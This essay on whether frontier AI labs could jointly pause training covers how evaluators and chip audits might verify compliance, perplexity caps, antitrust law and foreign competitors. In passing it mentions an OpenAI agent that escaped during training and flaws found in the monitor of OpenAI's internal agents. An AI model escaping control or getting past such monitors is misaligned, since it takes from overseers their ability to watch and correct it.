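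The pauses still count against the view that competition leaves a company no choice. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't. Two companies in a close race gave up days or weeks of training, apparently without an order from any government. But the longest delay is planned to last six weeks, less than a quarter of what the 2023 letter asked for, and every delay left some research running. They show that a company will stop briefly to repair something it thinks is broken, but not that it would stay stopped for six months when its own systems were working well.

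Either of the two later pauses could have led to a joint one. OpenAI could have offered on 25 September to extend its pause by a month if Anthropic and Google DeepMind paused too, and Anthropic could have made a similar offer when it put off its training run. There is no public record that either company made such an offer.

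## Whether compliance can be checked without state powers

OpenAI named no outsider who had confirmed either of its pauses in 2026, so its rivals had only its word that the training had stopped. Companies need better evidence than that if they are keeping a pause because the others are. Someone has to inspect each company or the machines it uses, and some promises are much harder to check than others.

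### What leaves a trace

Releases are the easiest to check, because a company can't sell a model without telling customers about it. A large training run is private, but it needs tens of thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, and outsiders can find those buildings. Outsiders can see almost nothing of how a company uses a finished model in-house, because the model runs on the same machines that serve customers and a researcher's request looks much like anybody else's. Algorithmic research, the search for better ways to train models, is even harder to observe, since much of it is thinking and many of the experiments are small.

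The 2023 letter covered only large training runs, so a pause on its terms would be easier to check than most. A pause meant to stop recursive self-improvement would also have to cover research and in-house use of models, and product launch dates reveal little about either. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the date when most of a company's staff first get a model is more useful than the launch date.

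### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can look into all four activities if the company lets them. They read internal records, compare the scores of unreleased models, and ask the researchers how to interpret them. Most experience with embedded evaluation so far comes from METR, the non-profit that investigated the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

On 12 September, Amodei promised evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give such access to a METR team, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand frontier models and own no shares in the company they assess.

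OpenAI also let METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research in for three weeks, and they found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents up to 21 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the repairs. A pause would need evaluators who stayed to confirm that a company had fixed the faults they found.

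Karpf asked who would pay the evaluators. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. Karpf also worried that evaluators would end up applying for jobs at the company they were checking, and this has already come close to happening. METR disclosed that one member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

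The evaluators have gained more freedom to publish, but Anthropic still controls much of the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal risk report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. In METR's next assessment, published in November, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

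METR does criticise the companies that give it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that one of its models was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The evaluators agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### What METR found, and what it could print

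The best test of private checking so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, but did not ask to try those models themselves.

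Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

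Uncertainty this wide is a serious problem for pacing. Suppose Anthropic had promised to improve its models at no more than one and a half times the old rate. METR's best guess would be that Anthropic had broken the promise, but few rivals would end an agreement over a guess so uncertain. A pause requires less precision, because an evaluator only has to determine whether a large training run is under way.

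METR found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR had no legal power to see any of Anthropic's documents, yet it published these findings in the month that Anthropic sold shares to the public.

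Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them for the same reason. METR wrote that readers must now rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

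The redactions matter less for a pause than they first appear to, because a rival needs to know whether Anthropic has stopped training, not how it trains, and METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions. It is more worrying that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information and that, midway through the assessment and before METR had reached any conclusion, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Evaluators checking a pause would need almost exactly that information. Anthropic evidently accepts this in principle, because its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three things that outsiders should monitor.

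The companies in a pause could close that gap with a contract that lists checks none of them may refuse and makes any refusal a breach. They could also appoint the evaluators jointly. Bot Mutiny notes that METR currently has to worry about losing future access if it complains about redactions. A company could not so easily shut out an evaluator who answered to all its rivals.

A government could go further and compel disclosure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should ask for METR's full report. A subpoena also binds a company that never signed a pause agreement, or that signed one and changed its mind.

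Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks it is premature to talk about verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge how good the evaluators are. Her objection applies strongly to a promise to train only safe models, but much less to a promise to start no training run above a certain size, because an evaluator can check whether that promise was kept. The objection applies again at the end of a pause if the companies have agreed to restart only once their models are safe.

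Speed also matters, because in a close race a company that cheated unnoticed for months might gain a lead its rivals could not close. METR published its findings a week after an eleven-week study. Evaluators who work on site all year could raise an alarm within days, if they did not need the company's approval first.

### The dispute over perplexity

Altman and Brockman would use perplexity to set their ceiling on capabilities. Their chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November as a common yardstick for all developers. To measure it, a company takes a model that has finished pre-training and runs it on text that was not in its training data. At each point, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text. The higher the probability it gives the actual next fragment, the lower its average error, which researchers call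 the loss. Perplexity is the loss expressed on another scale.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7, which means its predictions were roughly as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely text fragments. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki would define the common limits by this loss and tie each limit to a milestone in monitoring.

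A limit on a model's loss could catch progress that a limit on computing power would miss, because better methods can lower the loss on the same chips. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so an inspector who only counted chips would not have detected it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he thought loss had serious drawbacks as a basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives his most telling example. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about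 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. At recent rates, the frontier takes about a year to advance that far.

Kaplan also expects that companies would respond to a cap on pre-training by doing more reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". The OpenAI agent that escaped in September was being trained this way. Kaplan adds that the measure is easy to game and that each company's score depends on the text it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own private code, so nobody can compare the two curves directly.

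OpenAI's figures support his first point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity highly useful and wants every frontier developer to publish it.

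In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. He took 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and related each one's capability score to its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave similarly, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, and companies might put more effort into the later stages of training once a cap restricted the first. A cap on perplexity alone would therefore slow AI development without pausing it.

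His method also partly addresses the problem of comparison. He tested all 19 models on the same recent texts and corrected for differences in how they divide text into fragments. He could do this because anyone can download the models. Evaluators inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could run a common test on closed models, using text that none of the companies had seen. This would require the companies' permission but no law. A company could still game the test, so the evaluators would also have to watch the training that produced the model.

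### Counting chips

A pause defined by the size of training runs avoids much of this argument, because the number of operations in a run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they work. Yonadav Shavit developed the first detailed scheme for checking such a limit in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explained that hardware is a good thing to regulate because large clusters of chips are easy to detect, anyone can count chips, suppliers can withhold them from particular buyers, and very few companies make the most advanced ones.

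A training run of 10²⁷ operations would be about fifty times the usual estimate for GPT-4. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can manage, the run would take a single chip 11.6 million days. To finish in 100 days, a company would need about 116,000 chips, which would cost some $3.6 billion at 2025 prices. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so together they would use about 160 megawatts, as much as 135,000 American homes.

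A company could hardly hide that. The chip maker knows who bought the hardware, the electricity company has to supply the power, hundreds of people build and run the site, and satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment. Using fewer machines for longer would not help much, since 10,000 of the same chips would need more than three years. Even with chips three times as fast, the company would need almost 39,000.

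But frontier companies already have data centres of this size and would keep them busy during a pause, so chip counts and electricity bills show only the largest training run a company could carry out. To tell whether a training run is under way, a checker needs to know what the chips are computing.

Cloud records can help where a developer rents its machines. The provider already measures how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because it charges for them. It can usually see whether thousands of chips are working as a single cluster, as they do in a large training run. But Google trains its models in its own data centres, so rivals would have little reason to trust its records unless an outsider checked them. Inspectors who visit a data centre can see how the machines are connected and compare the equipment with what the company declared.

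Shavit proposes that each chip periodically store a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. The company would keep a full account of its training runs, and inspectors would select chips at random and check that the fingerprints matched the account. They could do this without learning the parameters or seeing the training data, so the company could keep its secrets.

Random selection lets inspectors check relatively few chips. Suppose a company owns a million chips and uses 116,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 40 chips at random, the chance that at least one took part in the run is more than 99%. This assumes that inspectors know about every chip and that nobody can alter the records.

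The method works much less well for small runs. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the run in the example. A run of that size needs only 116 chips for 100 days. Inspectors would have to check about 26,000 chips out of a million to have a 95% chance of finding one of the 116, and the run would use no more electricity than an ordinary office building. A pause at today's frontier could therefore rely on evidence that is hard to conceal, but a limit that falls every year would require a register of nearly every advanced chip.

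Much of the equipment is not ready either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways for states to check on one another. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Using several at once would protect against the failure of any one. But Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software to show which country a chip was in, which is useful against smuggling but does not show what the chip is computing. If a pause began this winter, anyone checking compliance would have to rely mainly on interviews, company records and visits.

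### Who could use each method

| Method | Company, by consent | Chip maker or cloud provider, by contract | Government, by law | State, against another state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators and interviews** | Can admit them and can refuse them | Little use | Can require access and take evidence under oath | Only if the other state agrees |
| **Chip counts** | Can open its books | Knows what it sold or rents out | Can demand sales records and search for undeclared chips | Rough estimates without consent |
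| **Power use and visits** | Can share its bills and admit inspectors | Can meter and inspect its own buildings | Can question electricity companies and enter sites | Satellite images, then inspections by treaty |
| **Cloud records** | Can let the provider release them | Has them for customers | Can demand them | Only if the other state agrees |
| **On-chip records** | Can switch them on | Could make them a condition of sale | Could make them compulsory | Only if both sides trust the chips |

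Private checkers would probably be good enough for a six-month pause on large training runs by half a dozen willing companies. The companies' main data centres are known, the runs are enormous, and evaluators could report whether a company had complied without exposing trade secrets. The need to check compliance therefore does not by itself prove Pichai right about the pause that Roose had in mind. But the companies would have to accept stricter terms than Anthropic gave METR, because a company that can refuse an awkward check can hide a breach.

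Private checks are weaker when a pause covers research and in-house use, because evaluators would depend heavily on what employees told them. An employee who speaks up may lose her job or be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A law can protect her and punish people who lie to investigators. Only governments can dependably examine a company that has not consented. A chip maker could require monitoring as a condition of buying new chips, but it could not easily add that condition to chips it had already sold.

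Verification between states depends on consent. A government can watch another country's data centres from space and recruit informants, but it cannot send inspectors without permission. It will also be reluctant to trust monitoring devices that its rival designed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American legislators called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoors". The two governments would probably have to design and test the devices together before either relied on them, and that work could take longer than the six-month pause the devices were meant to check.

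## Whether competition law forbids the agreement

Even if private evaluators can check that companies are pausing, the pause would still be an agreement between competitors to hold back their products. If an American court found it illegal, the companies might have to pay damages. Judges also generally refuse to enforce a contract whose terms carry out an illegal restraint of trade, so a company that cheated might keep the deposit it had promised to forfeit.

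### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 does not forbid a company from restraining itself on its own.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement between rivals outright, or *per se*, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. A plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed and caused harm, and the defendants may not argue that it also did some good. Prosecutors can treat such agreements as crimes, and the executives responsible can face up to ten years in prison.

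Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making possible a product that none of them could offer alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

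A pause could be found illegal under either test. Plaintiffs would call it a limit on output, because customers would get fewer new models than under competition. The companies would reply that judges condemn outright only the kinds of agreement they know well, and that no court has ruled on a joint halt to AI training for safety. That reply might well persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but the companies would still have trouble with its first step, because a pause is meant to make progress slower than it would be under competition.

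In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four biggest American car companies and their trade association under antitrust law, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay the research and installation of pollution controls. The companies settled that year without admitting guilt and promised not to restrain one another's work on the technology, so no judge decided whether such a pact is illegal outright. The case also differs from an AI pause because the technology the carmakers allegedly delayed would have protected the public, while the AI being held back might endanger it.

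### Safety as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an argument similar to the one AI companies would like to make, that this difference decides the matter. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed buildings and bridges could kill people. Without considering whether this was true, the Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

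The Court repeated the point in 2021, when it ruled against limits on education-related benefits for college athletes. It said it had regularly rejected the argument that a restraint should be excused because it serves important social aims other than competition.

A safety defence still has some value. In *Neeld v. National Hockey League* (1979), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a rule barring players who were blind in one eye. The league's main purpose was safety, and the rule hardly affected competition between teams. A pause would affect competition a great deal, so the case is more useful to companies that want to agree on a test than to those that want to agree to pause.

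The companies' best defense would be to argue that safety benefits their customers. Few buyers can tell whether a model will leak their data or damage their systems, and a shared delay for testing might give them a better product. But the dangers behind most calls for a pause, such as Amodei's botnet, would mainly harm people who aren't customers, so the argument is weakest for the most serious dangers. Even where it works, a plaintiff might reply that each company could have tested its own models without an agreement.

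### Which agreements are riskiest

No court has ruled on any of the agreements below, so the ranking is an estimate based on older cases.

| Agreement between AI companies | Likely test | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Share safety research** | Rule of reason | Low |
| **Adopt common safety standards** | Rule of reason | Low to moderate |
| **Hire the same outside auditor** | Rule of reason | Low if the auditor only tests and reports |
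| **Delay training together** | Probably rule of reason | High |
| **Delay release together** | Possibly condemned outright | Very high |

Congress reduced the antitrust risk of joint research in a 1984 law that it later expanded. Courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. These protections generally do not cover a promise to stay out of other research, so companies could not obtain them by calling a pause a research project.

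Standards create antitrust risk when competitors use them to exclude a rival. In the 1980s makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed the annual meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep competing plastic pipes out of its model code. The Supreme Court let the verdict against the steel-pipe makers stand in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). AI companies could reduce this risk by letting independent experts write the standard and applying it to everyone on the same terms. A standard that open-weight developers could not meet would give them reason to sue.

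An auditor who tests each company's models and publishes the results does not restrain any of them. The legal risk rises sharply if the companies also promise to stop training whenever the auditor finds a danger in a rival's model, as in Alaga and Schuett's proposal for coordinated pausing. That promise is an agreement to delay training together, no matter who gives the signal. Courts have long been willing to find a conspiracy among competitors who communicate only through a go-between.

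Agreeing to delay release is probably legally riskier than agreeing to delay training because the product already exists. Customers could point to a finished model that the companies had agreed to keep from them, and an economist could estimate what it would have been worth. The harm from a training pause is more speculative, since nobody knows how good the untrained model would have been. A joint 30-day hold on new products would be a more modest first step than a halt to training and would cost the companies much less, but it might be harder to defend.

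### Pausing separately

Competition law allows companies to pause at the same time if each decides for itself. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a plaintiff cannot start a case by alleging only that rivals behaved alike. The pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2026 count as separate decisions, since each company was responding to incidents in its own systems.

A conditional pledge is much harder to defend. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. No one proved that the distributors had discussed it with one another. The Court still found a conspiracy, because each knew that the others had received the same invitation and each went along with it. Four AI companies that separately published promises to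 pause if the other three did would be in much the same position. Publishing the pledges separately would therefore not make the arrangement unilateral, and making them public would mainly give plaintiffs evidence.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law with the Justice Department, has taken action against companies that invited a competitor to collude, even when the competitor did not accept. This may help explain why OpenAI did not publicly offer to extend its September pause if its rivals joined. It disclosed that pause a week after customers had sued it for coordinating.

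### The waiver request and the lawsuit

Amodei had acknowledged the legal problem in his September essay. He wanted the American government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Officials would not have to take part, but he thought certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver.

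Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation, and the next day Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Whether Altman was right not to wait depends on what the three companies were doing. They could share alignment research without much legal risk, but an agreement on how fast to improve their models would be near the bottom of the table. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at the firm V&E, takes a view closer to Altman's, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

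David Sacks had already rejected any exemption as a licence to form a cartel. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, made a similar argument, though as his personal opinion and without naming Anthropic. He said that companies seeking new regulations were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when they also wanted an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). His objection is strongest against companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, and weaker against a short exemption for a pause that lets newcomers catch up.

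By early October the Trump administration's position had hardened. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request to Congress and federal regulators as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The waiver in Amodei's essay is much narrower. It covers conversations, so executives could discuss a pause but not carry one out.

Congress has considered an even narrower measure. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption for AI labs that share information about threats, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Congress gave companies similar protection in 2015 for sharing information about cyberattacks.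 But the Banks–Schiff exemption would cover a warning that a model had helped someone make a weapon, not a promise to stop training models.

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for Northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and that this reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and they ask for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

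Their evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' endorsements as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that the companies' request for a waiver shows they understood the legal risk, and that their decision to go ahead without one shows intent. Any company that asks Washington for permission now has to consider that the request could be used against it in court.

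The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they oppose an agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as Huamani quotes the complaint. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Such an objection would have had little chance, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961, even when the lobbyists hope to hurt a competitor.

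The case looks weak on the public facts. An agreement requires a commitment to a common plan, but the executives had endorsed a direction without settling on a speed or a date. The companies kept releasing models afterward, so the subscribers will struggle to show that they lost anything. Lehane's confirmation that the labs were working together is probably their best evidence, but it does not show what, if anything, the labs agreed to do. Federal judges often take many months to decide whether a class action of this kind may proceed, so the companies will probably face this threat well into 2027.

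A real pause would give the next set of plaintiffs a much stronger case, because the companies would have signed an agreement with dates, and the evaluators who confirmed that training had stopped would also have confirmed the restraint of trade. If 40 million Americans pay $20 a month for an AI subscription and a six-month pause makes it worth 5% less to them, they would lose $240 million and could collect triple damages, $720 million, from any one of the companies. The richest companies could afford that, but a court order against the agreement would be a bigger problem because it would free every participant from its promise in the middle of the pause.

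### What antitrust experts advised

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI firms that agree to slow down for safety. The most common answer in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was to reject a formal exemption but welcome guidance from the enforcement agencies. One expert thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation and warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another suggested that a standard-setting body could address the safety concerns under existing law.

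One expert, whose answer is the most useful for judging a pause, doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against lost competition at all. The expert thought *Professional Engineers* arguably ruled it out, and feared that officials who accepted safety as a justification would soon have to accept other social aims. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because an agency can revise guidance more easily than Congress can revise a law. But if the expert is right about the case, guidance cannot make a pause legal, because it only explains how an agency reads the Sherman Act and cannot overrule the Supreme Court.

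Only a minority of the experts were open to an exemption. One who opposed any exemption wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly instead, arguing that developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to keep it safe. The support for guidance is therefore good evidence that companies can cooperate on safety under existing law, but weak evidence that they can agree to pause development.

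*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure AI safety talks without one, as a stopgap until Washington provides real leadership. Competitors in other industries already hold lawful meetings about safety. Their lawyers usually approve the agenda, attend the meeting and stop any discussion of prices or launch dates, and an outside body collects sensitive figures and shares only the totals. Such precautions suit talks about how to test for dangerous capabilities, but they would not help companies arrange a pause, because the companies would have to discuss when each would stop training and when it could resume.

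### Europe

The companies also sell in the European Union, where an American waiver would have no effect. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other technical cooperation, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

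But European law also has a more generous defence. An agreement can be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate it. In its guidelines on environmental agreements, the Commission accepts that benefits to society can count when the people who gain are largely the same as the customers. It also accepts that a company acting alone may be at a disadvantage if it goes first, which is close to what Pichai told Roose. AI companies could argue that nearly every European customer would gain from avoiding a catastrophe. They would still have to show that the pause made a catastrophe less likely, and that separate pauses would not have been enough.

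### What permission a pause would need

A company needs no permission to pause alone or to publish safety research. Guidance would probably be enough for common standards and a shared auditor. The Justice Department can already issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. During the Covid pandemic, the department aimed to answer urgent requests within seven days. But the letter does not bind the courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so a favorable one would not have prevented the subscribers from suing.

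Any waiver that an agency grants on its own authority has the same weakness. To be safe from lawsuits over a joint delay of training or release, the companies need an act of Congress. One existing law, the Defense Production Act, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the government used it to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But Congress wrote that part of the law mainly to prepare for emergencies and expand supply, so lawyers would have to stretch it to cover an agreement to produce less.

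Congress could pass a new antitrust exemption and leave the companies to organise a pause, or it could order the pause itself. An order would remove the antitrust problem more completely. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court held that landlords who charged the rents a city had fixed were obeying the law and had not conspired with anybody. AI companies that stopped training because a statute required it would be in the same position. Unlike an exemption, the statute would also bind Meta and any other American developer that had refused to sign.

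This supports Pichai, though he gave a different reason. He thought a pause would fail because competitors would carry on, whereas competition law could stop one even if every competitor were willing to join. Still, his "no way" is too strong, because companies can act without permission and risk a legal challenge. The Brazilian soy traders kept their pact for most of two decades before a cartel investigation threatened it. A six-month pause might be over before a judge ruled on it, although the companies would remain liable afterwards and could not count on a court to enforce the contract against a company that broke it. A pause therefore needs a statute more if it is long or relies heavily on contracts.

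## Developers outside the agreement

An American statute could force Meta to join a pause, but not Moonshot, which is based in Beijing. The pause would then last only as long as American companies and their government were willing to let foreign rivals catch up. Amodei accepts a similar limit on his milder plan. In the passage Berkowitz quotes, he warns that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead.

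### How quickly a lead runs out

Suppose the American companies are eight months ahead of their Chinese rivals, who keep improving as fast as the Americans did before the agreement. If the Americans stop, their lead is gone after eight months. If they continue at half speed, it lasts 16 months, and at three-quarters speed it lasts 32.

In all three cases the Americans give up eight months of progress. Pacing spreads the loss over a longer time, and researchers can study each improved model as it arrives. A full stop uses up the lead fastest, though it is easier to verify.

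How long a lead lasts depends as much on the followers' speed as on the leaders'. If the leaders move at a fraction *s* of their old pace and the followers at a fraction *f*, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(*f* − *s*) months. Suppose the followers lose a quarter of their speed, so *f* is 0.75. The eight-month lead then lasts almost 11 months instead of eight under a full stop, and 32 months instead of 16 under half-speed pacing. A modest slowdown among the followers therefore extends the lead much more under pacing than under a pause.

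### How long the lead is

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly released closed model first scored at least as well on an index of capabilities. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

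The research group Epoch AI finds a longer lag on its own index. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

These figures differ partly because they cover different models and years, and partly because they measure the lag differently. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. As *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains, an analyst can then count from the leader's model just above that score, count from the one just below, or fit smooth lines to both sides' scores. Raschka counts from the model that equals or beats the follower, which tends to give the shortest lag.

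Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private. Developers can prepare for a test they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. The top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, according to Caixin Global (2026), but even a gap that small could take many months to close.

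Forecasts based on trends are even less reliable. In June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend in one index and forecast in *Prediction* that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin had doubted his forecast because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

Three to seven months is a reasonable summary of the lead for publicly released models. The leaders also have unreleased models, which would make their true lead longer, although their rivals may have some too. The table shows how many months leads of this size would last.

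| Lead at the start | Leaders stop, followers keep their pace | Leaders stop, followers fall to half pace | Leaders go at half pace, followers at three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| **4 months** | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| **7 months** | 7 | 14 | 28 |

A six-month pause could therefore use up the whole lead halfway through or leave a little of it at the end.

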